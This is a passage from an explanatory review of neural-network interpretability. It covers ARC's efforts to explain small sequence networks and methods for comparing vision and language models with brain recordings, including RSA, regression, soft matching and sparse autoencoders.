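For ARC, explaining a network means estimating its accuracy from its weights instead of running it on examples. An estimate passes the easier of ARC's two tests if it matches the precision of random sampling (running the network on random inputs and counting its mistakes) with the same amount of computation. The harder test, surprise accounting, adds up in bits all the coincidences that the explanation relies on or leaves unexplained. ARC considers a network fully understood if this total is no larger than the number of bits of selection that training applied to the weights.

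ARC has spent most of its effort on networks that read a sequence of numbers one at a time and report the position of the second largest. With only two numbers, x₀ and x₁, the second largest is the smaller one. ARC wrote a perfect two-unit network for this case by hand. After the network reads the second number, one unit holds x₁ − x₀ if that is positive, and the other holds x₀ − x₁ if that is positive. The active unit determines the answer.

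The trained network has 10 parameters and works in nearly the same way. Its output is a weighted difference between the two numbers, and ARC worked out how the weights change between regions of inputs. In the two regions where mistakes can occur, the two weights are equal to within one part in 2,048. This predicts about one mistake in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. The explanation relies on 14 yes-or-no facts about the parameters, four comparisons, and two near-equalities worth 11 bits each, or 40 bits in total. ARC thinks training plausibly applied about that much selection, so it counts this network as fully understood.

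| Parameters | Numbers in the sequence | Accuracy of trained network | Accuracy of hand-built network | ARC's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 99.99% | 100% | Fully understood |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | 99.99% | More or less understood |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | 99% | Partly understood |

In the 432-parameter network, ARC worked out what five of the 16 units do. One keeps the largest number so far, not counting the latest. Others track the largest number with one number left out, which is useful because leaving out the largest gives the second largest. ARC extended this idea to a hand-built network with 22 units, but could not match most of the trained network's units to it. The trained network's other 11 units are mostly densely connected, and the approximations get worse for more complex units.

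ARC challenged other researchers to produce an estimate for this network that matches random sampling, which it says would be "a major research breakthrough". People who replied to the post described what more of the units do, but none reported an estimate that met the challenge. ARC has since announced a contest, with a prize pool of at least $100,000, for better ways to estimate the outputs of networks with random weights.

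### Size, task or residue?

The number of parameters cannot be the whole difficulty, because the network that adds numbers modulo 113 has about 500 times as many parameters as the one that ARC cannot fully explain. Part of the difference is that the two explanations are held to different standards. Nobody has required an explanation of the adding network to predict how often the network makes mistakes, and it makes almost no mistakes.

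The task also affects how completely a network can be understood. In clock arithmetic, every number plays the same role, so one formula can cover hundreds of units. In the network trained to find the second-largest number, each number arrives at a different step, and the units do different things. Size still matters within a single task. ARC could check the 10-parameter network region by region, but the number of regions grows exponentially with the length of the sequence.

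The remaining difficulty is the residue, the part of the weights in which nobody has found a pattern. In all the networks that Nanda's group and ARC explained, a clean version of the algorithm outperformed the trained network. The clean version explains why the network succeeds, but explaining its mistakes also requires accounting for how the trained weights differ from it. In the adding network, the right answer usually scores so far above the others that the residue doesn't change the output. In the 432-parameter network, about one answer in twenty is wrong, and nobody could predict which from an account that ignored the residue. Such an account falls short of the mechanic's kind of understanding, which includes knowing when the machine will fail.

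Lillicrap and Kording argued that networks are hard to describe briefly because the world is full of separate facts. These tasks involve no such facts, and their solutions fit in a few lines, so training can evidently add complexity. This added complexity is less of a problem if one only needs to know how it behaves on average. The angles in Yip's networks look random, but a reader can follow the integral without knowing any of them. ARC hopes something similar holds for networks in general, and reports fairly general methods that match sampling on some problems involving random quantities. It wants algorithms to produce the estimates, and describes this approach as "ambitious" and "mechanistic", but perhaps not as "interpretability".

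## How directly can a model be matched to a brain?

The clock and pizza algorithms give the same answers by different methods. Similarly, a network that recognises objects as well as a monkey may use a different method from the monkey's, and we would then learn little about how the monkey recognises objects even from a complete account of the network. Researchers test for resemblance beyond performance in several ways, which the table lists from least to most direct.

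| Comparison | What has to agree | What can still differ |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Answers and mistakes on the same images | Everything inside the two systems |
| Geometry | Which images produce similar responses | Which unit or neuron responds to what |
| Linear prediction | Each neuron's response and a weighted sum of the model's units | The roles of single units, and anything in the model that the brain lacks |
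| Unit matching | Responses of single units and single neurons | How each system computes those responses |
| Images designed with the model | Predicted and recorded responses to unusual new images | How each system computes those responses |
| Cells and wiring | Parts of the model and particular types of cell and connection | Details within cells |

### Answers and mistakes

Two systems that recognise objects well will agree on most images simply because both are usually right. Suppose a person and a network each get 90% of images right and their mistakes are unrelated. They will both be right on 81% of the images and both wrong on 1%, which makes 82% agreement by chance. Cohen's kappa allows for this:

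κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If the two agree on 91% of the images, κ is 0.09/0.18, or 0.5. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (Qian, Geisler and Wei, 2025) cites studies in which κ between people and networks stayed low as networks became more accurate, although training on larger and more varied data made them behave more like people.

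Networks can also reach human accuracy by using different cues from those people use. *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025) describes an online game in which people marked the parts of a photograph that helped them recognise the object, and compares the resulting maps with the pixels that most affected each network's decision. The closest match came from a network trained on images altered to fool it (adversarial training), which captured about half of the variance in the human maps. More accurate networks matched the human maps much less closely, and some relied on backgrounds or watermarks.

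### Geometry

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares how two systems arrange the same images. Each image i produces a list of responses xᵢ in the model and another in the brain. For each system, researchers calculate how much the responses to every pair of images differ, for instance as

Dᵢⱼ = 1 − corr(xᵢ, xⱼ).

The RSA score is the correlation between the model's differences and the brain's. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues, 2026) tested on 102 short video clips, or 5,151 pairs.

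RSA requires no fitting and no matching of individual units to neurons. But a high score may reflect the choice of images. If every aeroplane in the set is against a blue sky and every dog is on grass, a system that responds only to shape and one that responds only to colour will group the images similarly.

Strong features can also outweigh weak ones. If responses to one feature vary three times as widely as responses to another, the first contributes nine times as much to the squared distances between images. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Representation biases*, warn that trained networks may represent simple features more strongly and consistently than complex ones. Two systems could therefore score as similar because they share the simple features, even if their behaviour depends on complex features that they don't share.

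### Predicting each neuron

Most encoding models use ridge regression. For each neuron or voxel, researchers choose weights w that minimise

Σᵢ (yᵢ − w·xᵢ)² + α‖w‖²,

where yᵢ is the recorded response to image i and xᵢ is the list of the model's activations. In matrix form, the solution is

w = (XᵀX + αI)⁻¹Xᵀy.

The penalty α keeps the weights small. Without it, a model with more features than images could usually fit the recordings exactly, including the noise. Höfling and colleagues, for example, had 5,919 features and 1,000 training clips. They tested the predictions on clips they had not used for fitting.

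Regression predicts how a particular neuron will respond, which RSA does not, but it is also a more lenient test. It can amplify a feature the model represents weakly and discard one the brain lacks, while either mismatch would lower an RSA score.

A neuron responds differently each time an animal sees the same image, so even a perfect model would make errors. To correct for this, researchers split the data from each system into halves and calculate

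r_corrected = r(A, B) / √(r(A₁, A₂) × r(B₁, B₂)).

Here r(A, B) is the typical correlation between a half of A and a half of B, and the other two terms measure how well the two halves of each system agree. When the halves come from different repetitions, the model's term is 1 because its activations do not vary between repetitions. If the two halves of a neuron's data correlate at 0.64, no model can be expected to correlate with either half above √0.64 = 0.8. A model that reaches 0.6 therefore gets a noise-corrected score of 0.6/0.8 = 0.75.

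The correction becomes unstable when the halves barely agree, and researchers often drop such recordings. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) compares 162 models with recordings from the IT cortex of two macaques, but uses only the 298 most reliable of 576 channels. Such scores describe the part of the cortex that responds consistently to pictures.

### Matching unit to neuron

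A stricter test pairs each unit with a single neuron. Khosla and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, extended this to systems of different sizes:

score = max Σᵢⱼ Pᵢⱼ corr(uᵢ, nⱼ).

Here uᵢ is the response of unit i to all the images, nⱼ is the response of neuron j, and Pᵢⱼ is the nonnegative weight given to that pair. With N units and M neurons, each unit's weights add up to 1/N and each neuron's to 1/M. If N and M are equal, the score is the average correlation under the best one-to-one pairing. If there are three units and six neurons, each unit's weight is divided among at least two neurons.

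Soft matching lowers the similarity score when units have no counterpart. A simpler rule would match each neuron to its most similar unit and ignore the remaining units. A very wide layer would then look similar to almost any brain area, because it would contain a good match for nearly every neuron.

A small example shows how much the choice of method matters. Suppose a model has two independent units, a and b, with equal variance, and a brain has two neurons that mix them:

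n₁ = (a + b)/√2 and n₂ = (a − b)/√2.

If two images differ by p in a and by q in b, the squared distance between them in the brain is

(p + q)²/2 + (p − q)²/2 = p² + q²,

which is also the squared distance in the model. RSA based on these distances gives a perfect score. Linear regression does too, because each neuron is a weighted sum of the units. But every unit has a correlation of 1/√2 with every neuron, or about 0.71, apart from b and n₂, whose correlation is −0.71. The best pairing is a with n₂ and b with n₁, and it scores 0.71.

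If a responds to fur and b to wheels, both labels would be wrong if copied onto the neurons. *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (Longon, Klindt and Khosla, 2025) shows that the correlation falls to 1/√n when each neuron mixes n features equally, so superposition can make two systems with the same features look different.

### Does better recognition still bring better prediction?

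Interest in these comparisons grew after *Deep Neural Networks Rival the Representation of Primate IT Cortex* (Cadieu, Hong and colleagues, 2014) compared deep networks with recordings from two macaques. The researchers showed the monkeys 1,960 images for a tenth of a second each and recorded from 168 sites in IT and 128 in V4. The images placed objects from seven categories on random backgrounds, at varying sizes, positions and angles. The researchers then tested how accurately they could identify an object's category from the responses of each brain area and each model. Models of V1 and V2 performed near chance. The latest deep networks did as well as IT, after the researchers allowed for noise and the number of recording sites.

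Networks that did well on this test also predicted the responses of individual sites well. Cadieu and colleagues concluded only that shared mechanisms could no longer be ruled out on the basis of performance. Linsley and colleagues report that, in other early work, a network trained only to classify objects matched neural responses better than one trained directly to predict them. Many researchers therefore hoped that progress in computer vision would also produce better models of the brain.

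Linsley and colleagues report that networks' predictions of neural responses in inferior temporal (IT) cortex improved with accuracy on ImageNet until networks classified about 70% of images correctly. At that point, they explained about half of the variance in the neurons' responses. More accurate networks have since predicted the responses less well. In a separate comparison of several hundred networks, 111 reached human accuracy on a version of ImageNet. EVA-02, a 2023 network that surpassed human accuracy, matched IT no better than a small network from 2019.

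Those networks differed in many ways at once, so their comparison cannot isolate the effect of scale. Gokce and Schrimpf (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, trained over 600 models under controlled conditions and fitted curves to their scores:

neural score = 0.48 − 0.55 C^(−0.16)

behavioural score = 1 − 1.4 C^(−0.06),

where C is the amount of computation used in training, in units of 10¹³ operations. The neural score levels off at 0.48, while the behavioural score approaches a perfect 1. The approach is very slow, however. Halving the remaining gap takes 2^(1/0.06), or about 100,000, times as much computation, so the prediction of perfect agreement extrapolates far beyond the data.

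Gokce and Schrimpf found a plateau and Linsley and colleagues found a decline, but neither result suggests that larger classifiers will predict the visual cortex better. Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, still cite a positive correlation between performance and prediction across many models. That correlation could hold across the full range from weak to strong networks, yet disappear among the strongest.

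Qian and colleagues found that the more accurate a network was on ImageNet, the less it agreed with monkeys (r = −0.70), using a measure that combines behaviour and internal responses. For each pair of categories, such as cars and planes, they found the direction in a system's responses that best separates the two. An image's position along this direction shows how strongly the responses favour one category over the other. They correlated these positions between systems, image by image. The correlation between two monkeys was 0.57 in V4 and IT combined, while the correlation between 43 networks and the monkeys averaged 0.29. Neither adversarial training nor larger training sets improved the agreement. The recordings came from only two animals, with 100 neurons from each, but the trend across networks is strong.

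The match looks better in brain scans. Höfling and colleagues tested 47 image and video models on scans of ten people. With linear regression, the best models predicted a person's responses at least as well as other people's scans did in almost every visual region, but they did not reach that level with RSA. The models' advantage over other people's scans in regression may be partly technical, because model features contain no measurement noise.

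Engineers can also train encoding models on data from many people at once. *A foundation model of vision, audition, and language for in-silico neuroscience* (2026) describes a model that predicts brain scans of hundreds of people as they watched, listened or read. The model builds on the method that came first in a 2025 prediction contest. It treats the brain as a passive observer, so it does not model how people act.

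### Do single units matter?

RSA and regression ignore which neuron does what. This would be harmless if the brain divided features among its neurons arbitrarily, so that any mixture of the same features would work equally well. In that case, there would also be no reason to expect the labelled parts of a network to match particular neurons.

Khosla and Williams measured the soft-matching score between two image networks, then gradually rotated the activations of one of them, which mixes its units without changing the geometry. The score fell steadily as the rotation increased, both for early and late layers and for pairs of networks that differed in their starting weights, architecture or training images. The units of different networks had therefore come to align with similar, though not identical, directions in activation space, which researchers call privileged axes.

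Brains also seem to have privileged axes. In a conference abstract, *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*, Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) report that these axes are consistent between individuals, between networks, and between brains and networks trained on the same sense. They also found that these axes reduce the number of active neurons and the amount of wiring needed.

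*Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks* points out that networks for which faces and food have no special importance also develop units selective for particular classes. The importance of faces and food to people may therefore not fully explain why the brain has neurons for them. A more general explanation is that each unit applies its nonlinear step separately. In the example with two units, suppose the next step sets negative values to zero. The model's first unit then changes its behaviour where a crosses zero, but the brain's first neuron changes where a + b crosses zero. No weighted sum of the outputs can move this boundary, so the two systems would no longer match linearly after the step.

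Yamins and Nayebi turned this reasoning into a theorem. If two networks match linearly at two neighbouring layers, then in the earlier layer

share of matched axes ≥ m/d,

where d is the number of units and m is the smallest number of nonlinear units with which the layer could do the task. If the task requires 600 units and the layer has 1,000, at least 60% of the axes must match. The basic theorem assumes exact linear matches, but there is also a version for approximate ones. The guarantee is weak for networks with many unnecessary units, and engineers can prune ordinary networks heavily. Nobody knows how close the brain comes to the minimum.

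### Only mappings that work between two animals

If a unit-by-unit test is too strict and regression is too lenient, researchers need a principled standard between the two. The philosopher Rosa Cao and the neuroscientist Daniel Yamins proposed allowing only the transformations needed to map one animal's responses onto another's. A strict one-to-one pairing would fail even between two people, because one person can have twice as many neurons in the neocortex as another.

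Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2025), in *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms*, define the inter-animal transform class as the strictest set of functions that maps responses between subjects as accurately as possible. They first looked for it in networks trained from different random weights, which served as artificial animals. Linear regression mapped intermediate layers onto each other only moderately well. But the units' inputs, before the nonlinear step, were almost linearly related. The researchers therefore undid the nonlinear step σ, applied a linear map, and redid the step:

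predicted response = σ(W σ⁻¹(x) + b).

This was much more accurate than linear regression. A far more flexible seven-layer network, trained on a million examples, did hardly any better.

A good mapping must also keep different brain areas apart. Thobani and colleagues measured this with the silhouette score,

s = (between − within) / max(between, within),

where "within" is the average dissimilarity between the same area in different animals and "between" is the average dissimilarity between different areas. If these are 0.4 and 0.8, s is 0.5. A stricter method might raise them to 0.8 and 0.9, which lowers s to 0.11. It makes different areas look more different, but it also fails to recognise the same area in two animals.

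Soft matching had this problem in the artificial animals, in 31 mice and in people. For the mice, the best mapping again allowed for the nonlinear step, although the researchers had to guess the form of that step. For brain scans, ordinary ridge regression did best, perhaps because each voxel averages over too many neurons for the nonlinear step to show.

Small samples may explain part of soft matching's poor performance. If researchers record a few hundred of an area's many neurons in each mouse, a neuron's true counterpart in another mouse will usually be missing from the data. Regression can compensate by combining several partial matches. Thobani and colleagues also accept the evidence for privileged axes and suggest that the right mapping would mix neurons only within small groups.

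Their proposal also requires mapping in both directions between model and brain, as one would between two animals. A model that contains everything in a brain area plus a thousand unrelated features can predict the area perfectly, but the area cannot predict those extra features. In one comparison, ordinary networks and networks trained to place similar units near each other predicted human scans about equally well. When the scans were used to predict the units, some of the spatially constrained networks scored clearly better than the ordinary ones. However, a model may score badly on this reverse test because nobody recorded the neurons that correspond to some of its units.

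### The objection from permissive mappings

Critics argue that a good linear fit can make different systems look similar. Suppose a network recognises cats by their fur and a monkey recognises them by their shape. Cats in photographs have both, so the network's fur units will predict the monkey's shape neurons, even on photographs held back for testing. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues prominently argued against deep networks as models of human vision in 2022. Colaço and colleagues cite them for the finding that networks rely too much on texture, and Höfling and colleagues cite them among critics who complain that claims of similarity usually rest on correlations rather than causal tests.

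Several results support the objection. Using regression, Khosla and Williams found that networks trained to recognise objects predicted three streams of the human visual system about equally well, although neuroscientists think the streams serve different purposes. Under soft matching, the networks best matched the stream associated with object recognition. Yamins and Nayebi acknowledge that even untrained networks often predict neural responses well above chance.

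Also in 2022, Nicholas Sexton and Bradley Love challenged the supposed correspondence between network layers and brain areas. According to Colaço and colleagues, Sexton and Love mapped recorded brain activity onto a network's layers and examined how this affected the network's classifications. Activity from early visual areas reproduced the network's performance only when they mapped it to a late layer, whereas the usual account pairs early areas with early layers.

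Defenders reply that a linear map is less permissive than it sounds. Neurons and units both respond to images in highly nonlinear ways, so Yamins and Nayebi consider it very unlikely that a weighted sum would link two unrelated sets of responses. They add that early, middle and late layers tend to match early, middle and late areas best, and that having many features would not be enough to produce this pattern. Sexton and Love's result casts doubt on this second point.

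Cao and Yamins also offer a reason to expect real similarity, which they call the contravariance principle. The harder a task is, the fewer ways a system of a given size can do it, so two systems that succeed are likely to resemble each other. The clock and pizza algorithms show that an easy task can have several solutions. But this argument depends on the brain and the network having the same task. Networks that now beat people at labelling photographs may have been optimised for a different task from the brain's, which would fit the declining scores that Linsley and colleagues report.

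Researchers have also made the tests stricter. Every brain region resembles some regions more than others, and Höfling and colleagues found that this pattern is very similar from person to person. They tested whether the model layer that best matches a region also shares that region's pattern of similarity to all the other regions. Even top-ranked models often failed, and models with nearly equal scores on the usual test differed sharply on this one.

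Another option is to limit the number of units in the regression. *Modeling Visual Cortex with Layerwise Multiscale Manifold Capacity Maximization* (2026) reports that trained networks are easier to tell from random ones when each prediction can use only a few units. But Thobani and colleagues found that sparse regression made mappings between people's brains less accurate and less able to distinguish brain areas. A sparse mapping may therefore be easier to read and useful for comparing models, even if it does not describe well how one brain maps onto another.

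The critics are right that a high score from one-way regression does not establish a shared mechanism, but it does not rule one out either. The stricter tests have found some real correspondence, including axes that match better than chance.

### Images made to test the model

Researchers can separate fur from shape by choosing images in which the two do not go together. They can go further by using the model to design images that should produce a particular response, then showing them to the animal. Colaço and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Pouya Bashivan, Kohitij Kar and James DiCarlo, in which a deep network predicted responses to new kinds of stimuli much better than traditional models did. Later work applied this approach to compact models of V4.

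*Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations* (2025) recorded IT responses to more than 10,000 photographs and fitted a linear map from an adversarially trained network to the recording sites. It then used this model to design image changes that would alter the activity of a chosen population of neurons. *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization* (2025) applies a similar method to human brain scans.

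A model that passes such a test has captured more than the coincidences in ordinary photographs, because the researchers relied on the model alone to choose images that would push the neurons' responses in a particular direction. The model still might not compute those responses the way the brain does, and a linear map with thousands of weights is still hard to interpret.

### Cells and wiring

The most direct comparison would match each part of a model to a type of cell and each connection to a pathway between cells. The retina is a good place to try this because its circuits are simpler than those of the cortex. Linsley and colleagues describe networks trained from scratch to predict the recorded responses of salamander ganglion cells, which send the eye's output to the brain. Researchers examined the networks' units and arrived at mechanistic explanations of poorly understood effects such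 as motion anticipation, in which the cells respond ahead of a moving object. To confirm such an explanation, they would have to find the cells that correspond to the units and show that interfering with those cells has the predicted effect.

Researchers who compare networks with the visual areas V4 and IT match layers to areas, and sometimes units to the responses of neurons. They don't usually identify a unit with a type of cell or a weight with a connection in the brain.

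## Do sparse features match the brain better than raw units?

If a network and a brain represent the same features but combine them differently across units and neurons, comparing raw units understates how much the two share. Separating the network's features with a sparse autoencoder (SAE) should then raise the measured similarity.

Packing can defeat even linear regression. In the earlier example, a brain mixed two features into two neurons, and regression undid the mixing. It can't do this when there are more features than units. Suppose four features, z₁ to z₄, vary independently, each with a variance of 1, and networks A and B each store them in two units:

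a₁ = z₁ − z₂ and a₂ = z₃ − z₄

b₁ = z₁ − z₃ and b₂ = z₂ − z₄.

The best linear prediction of b₁ from A's units is

½(a₁ − a₂) = ½(z₁ − z₂ − z₃ + z₄).

The error, ½(z₁ + z₂ − z₃ − z₄), has a variance of 1. Since b₁ has a variance of 2, the prediction explains only half of that variance, and the same is true for b₂. Anyone who relied on this score would conclude that the networks share only half their content, though they represent the same four features.

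If the features are sparse, both networks retain all the information about them. Suppose no feature is ever negative and no two are present at once. Then a₁ is positive only when feature 1 is present and negative only when feature 2 is. Setting negative values of a₁ to zero recovers z₁, and doing the same with −a₁ recovers z₂. All four features can be recovered from A this way, and a weighted sum of them predicts B perfectly. (Features that never coincide are not quite independent, but the prediction from raw units still explains exactly half the variance.) An SAE could learn to recover the features this way, because its encoder also sets negative values to zero.

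### How packing lowers the scores

Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, worked out the effect for any number of features. They describe each network by a matrix with a row for each unit and a column for each feature. Call the two matrices A and B. If the features are independent and have equal variance, the RSA score approaches

tr(GH) / √(tr(G²) × tr(H²)), where G = AᵀA and H = BᵀB,

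and tr adds up the numbers on a matrix's diagonal. In the example this is 4/√(8 × 8), or 0.5 again. The features themselves have dropped out of the formula, so if two networks represent the same ones, the score depends only on how they pack them. The regression score also depends only on the two matrices.

If each network packs n features into m units at random, the score is roughly m/(m + n). With 100 units and 1,000 features, the score is 0.09, which suggests that the networks have almost nothing in common. But if only ten features are present at a time, 100 units should be enough to recover all 1,000. Liu and colleagues estimate that recovery takes about k ln(n/k) units when k features are present at a time, which is 46 units here.

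Packing can reverse a ranking. If the networks share only a fraction u of their features, the same calculation gives a score of about u × m/(m + n). Two 500-unit networks that share half of their 1,000 features would score 0.17, nearly twice the score of two 100-unit networks that share all 1,000. Liu and colleagues found such reversals in simulations.

They acknowledge that random packing is the worst case. Networks with similar designs may pack features similarly, and neuroscientists find cells with much the same preferences, such as for edges or faces, in different individuals and species. The evidence for privileged axes also suggests similar packing. The more similarly a network and a brain pack their features, the less an SAE can improve the match between them.

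Liu and colleagues tested the theory on pairs of trained vision networks. For most pairs and layers, one network's sparse code predicted the other's activations better than the first network's raw activations did. But the test favoured the sparse code, because the researchers trained the two sparse autoencoders (SAEs) jointly and required each network's code to reconstruct both networks' activations. Some improvement would therefore be likely even without superposition.

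Researchers have also used superposition to explain why some networks match one another, or the brain, better than others do. Liu and colleagues suggest that larger networks resemble one another more because they can pack features less tightly. Longon and colleagues suggest that the most accurate networks may have stopped improving as models of the brain because they pack features more tightly. Both could be right, but neither paper measures how tightly these networks pack their features, and without that measurement superposition can be used to explain either a rise or a fall in the match score.

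### From toy networks to brain scans

Longon and colleagues first trained pairs of toy networks on data they generated from 64 known features, each present 10% of the time. The networks had 8, 16 or 32 units, and the two in each pair started from different weights. The researchers compared how the two networks had arranged the features they shared. For nearly every unit, the most similar unit in the other network had a correlation below 0.5, so networks that differ only in their starting weights pack the same features differently.

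They next compared the networks through their SAEs, and repeated the exercise with full-sized vision networks and brain scans.

| Comparison | Method | Score with sparse features instead of raw units |
|---|---|---|
| Toy networks, 8 units | Soft matching | Lower |
| Toy networks, 16 and 32 units | Soft matching | Much higher |
| Two ResNet50 networks, middle layer | Soft matching | Lower |
| Two ResNet50 networks, late layer | Soft matching | Higher |
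| Two vision transformers, middle and late layers | Soft matching | Higher, especially in the late layer |
| One network's sparse features to another's raw units | Regression | Generally higher |
| One network's sparse features to another's sparse features | Regression | Lower, except for the largest toy networks |
| ResNet50 to brain | Regression | 13.9% higher |
| Vision transformer to brain | Regression | 3.5% higher |

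Unpacking did not always help. The toy networks with 8 units had few features in common, so unpacking them could not reveal much agreement. Longon and colleagues think the features in the middle layer of ResNet50 are simple enough to need little packing, so the SAE's reconstruction errors outweighed the benefit of unpacking. This is plausible, but nobody can check it directly, because the true features of a real network are unknown. Errors also accumulate when both sides of a regression pass through an SAE. Unpacking one side should be enough, since regression can mix the recovered features into whatever combinations the other side contains.

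That helps with brain scans, which provide too little data to train a reliable SAE. The scans came from the Natural Scenes Dataset, a large public collection of brain responses to photographs. The researchers used data from four people who had each seen 10,000 photographs three times, and predicted the responses of 7,000 to 9,000 voxels per person in late visual areas. The gains in the table are for one person, and the other three showed a similar pattern. The researchers trained the SAEs only on the networks' activations, so the improvement cannot come from fitting the SAEs to the brain.

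The better match may still not come from undoing superposition. The SAE's encoder adds a nonlinear step, and Thobani and colleagues found that allowing for a nonlinear step improved predictions between networks, without any reference to superposition. Longon and colleagues used SAEs with random weights to control for the larger number of entries and their sparsity. This doesn't control for the way training adapts the SAE's nonlinear step to photographs, and they accept that a trained SAE may build new representations instead of recovering old ones. The ResNet50 comparison also used activations from only one position in the image. Regression on a full layer would have many more activations to use, so the sparse features might add less.

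### One entry for each voxel

Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Bridge The Deep Learning Model and The Brain*, paired each voxel with a single SAE entry instead of using regression. Their method, SAE-BrainMap, involved training an SAE on every layer of six vision networks. For each voxel in all eight people in the Natural Scenes Dataset, they then found the entry whose values across the photographs were most similar to the voxel's responses. Cosine similarity after standardising both sets of numbers, which is equivalent to correlation, reached 0.76.

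That figure is for the best pair in the highest-scoring person. The best match for an average voxel was only 0.24. Mao and colleagues list no value above 0.64 for any single network, which is hard to reconcile with a maximum of 0.76 across all the networks.

A search through many candidates can produce a high maximum by luck. If researchers compare a voxel with N unrelated candidates over n images, the highest correlation will be roughly

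√(2 ln N / n).

With 16 SAE entries per unit, a vision transformer with 12 layers of 768 units has about 147,000 entries. For 9,000 photographs, the formula gives a match of about 0.05 expected by chance, so luck does not explain even the average match.

But a large pool of image features, like a very wide layer, can contain good matches for many voxels, and some of these could be raw units or random mixtures of units. Showing that sparse features match better would require searching a comparable number of raw units and random mixtures. In their main results, Mao and colleagues compare the six networks with one another and with fitted encoding models, but not with raw units or random mixtures.

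They also calculated the similarities before the step that sets negative values to zero, when each SAE entry is still a weighted sum of the layer's activations. The experiment therefore compared voxels with directions that an SAE had learned, not with its sparse code.

Single directions still did surprisingly well. For a vision transformer trained to match photographs with captions, the best entry for a voxel averaged a similarity of 0.23, compared with 0.28 for the predictions of a fitted encoding model. The entries that best matched the brain's areas for faces, bodies, scenes, written words and food also responded most strongly to pictures of those things. This mapping has modest accuracy, but it uses only one readable term per voxel, which is about as short as a mapping can be.

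### Sentences

Lepori, Kay and Tuckute (2026) ran a more careful test on language in *Interpreting Brain Responses to Language with Sparse Features from Language Models*. Eight people had listened to 200 varied sentences, three times each, in an unusually powerful scanner. The researchers ran the same sentences through Gemma 2 2B and averaged a middle layer's activations over each sentence. They then tried to predict each voxel's responses from either the raw activations or an SAE's features.

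With 200 sentences and 32,000 SAE entries, the formula above gives about 0.3, so the best single entry could appear to match the brain well by chance. Lepori and colleagues therefore selected the entries and fitted their weights on four-fifths of the sentences, then tested the predictions on the rest. They selected the entries with a form of regression that sets most weights to zero.

An average of 18 SAE entries per voxel predicted the responses about as well as the raw activations did, and a second type of SAE did somewhat worse. In the brain's language areas, the same selection method picked a similar number of raw units, so the SAE entries did not make the mapping shorter. Their advantage is that many of them have labels people can read.

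Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Map Brain-LLM Alignment onto Cortical Semantic Topography*, also found little difference in accuracy. In scans of eight people listening to stories, replacing a model's activations with an SAE's reconstruction changed the correlation between predicted and recorded responses by no more than 0.01. The SAE entries that concerned meaning reached a correlation of 0.285 on their own, while a random selection of entries with the same total variance reached 0.213. Much of the score therefore does not depend on which entries are chosen.

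Both results are consistent with the gains in vision. Superposition lowers the score only if a weighted sum of raw units can't reproduce the features relevant to the voxel. In a language model, the most important features may have directions distinct enough for ordinary regression to recover them.

The type of feature also matters. Alicia Zeng and Jack Gallant (2025) applied dictionary learning to single-word embeddings, lists of numbers that each represent one word. Lepori and colleagues tested the resulting 1,000 features on their own set of 200 separate sentences and found that SAE entries, which also reflect the surrounding text, predicted brain responses better. This may not be the fairest test of Zeng and Gallant's method, because they had worked with narratives.

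### Difficulty and content

Some voxels respond more strongly to sentences that are hard to process, regardless of topic. Lepori and colleagues measured difficulty by surprisal, −log P(word given the preceding text), averaged over the sentence. For the voxels that responded most to difficult sentences, surprisal alone predicted responses as well as surprisal and model features together. For voxels that preferred abstract or concrete sentences, adding the features improved the predictions substantially.

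The language areas differed in the same way. Surprisal did relatively well in the frontal areas, and the features did not significantly improve the predictions in one of them, the middle frontal gyrus. The features clearly improved the predictions in the temporal areas. The middle frontal gyrus also gained least, and the anterior temporal area most, in two other data sets, one from five people reading 1,000 sentences and the other from people listening to nine stories.

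The labels made the descriptions more specific. Among the 160 voxels that preferred abstract sentences, an entry for places and scenes lowered the predicted response in 156, and an entry for emotions and relationships raised it in 144.

Some voxels responded reliably to sentences but tracked neither difficulty nor abstractness. Among these, Lepori and colleagues found 32 whose responses could be predicted from the same few entries, including ones labelled as relationships, possessive pronouns and people taking part in events. They then searched the rest of the left hemisphere for voxels with the same profile. In five of the eight people, 143 of the 178 voxels they found lay in a region that other researchers had linked to thinking about what other people believe, compared with 20 of 86 voxels that the entries predicted well but with a different profile. Because the search used no information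 about location, this agreement is good evidence that the profile reflects something real. The other three people did not clearly show this pattern.

The list of entries for any one voxel is less reliable. When the researchers split the sentences into two halves and repeated the selection on each, the most frequently chosen entries were largely the same. But for a typical voxel, only about a fifth to a quarter of the entries chosen in either half appeared in both. Researchers can therefore say with some confidence what a group of voxels responds to, but they can't give an exact formula for a single voxel.

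### Which features carry the match?

Lepori and colleagues preferred a Matryoshka SAE, which orders its entries from general to specific. During training, the first group of entries must roughly reconstruct the activations on its own, and each later group must add finer detail. Although the first 128 entries make up only 0.4% of the dictionary, the regressions selected them far more often than their number would suggest, and they predicted activity in the language areas better than any later group. The researchers checked that the later entries were not simply inactive on these sentences.

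The researchers conclude that the brain and the language model organise language partly along the same broad lines, and that the match does not depend on peculiarities of the model. But other models may not share a feature that is general within one model. Two of the most widely used entries are active on the first token of a text. Because the researchers averaged activity over each sentence, these entries in effect measured how many tokens it contained. All the sentences had the same number of words, and Gemma splits rare words into several tokens, so the entries probably predicted brain responses because they indicated rare words. A model that divided words differently would give different counts.

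A feature that many different networks learn is a better candidate for one that brains also use. Longon and colleagues cite Chen and Bonner's *Universal dimensions of visual representation* (2025) among studies of universality, the occurrence of the same representations in different networks. Superposition makes universality harder to assess. In the example with four features,

a₁ − a₂ = b₁ − b₂ = z₁ − z₂ − z₃ + z₄,

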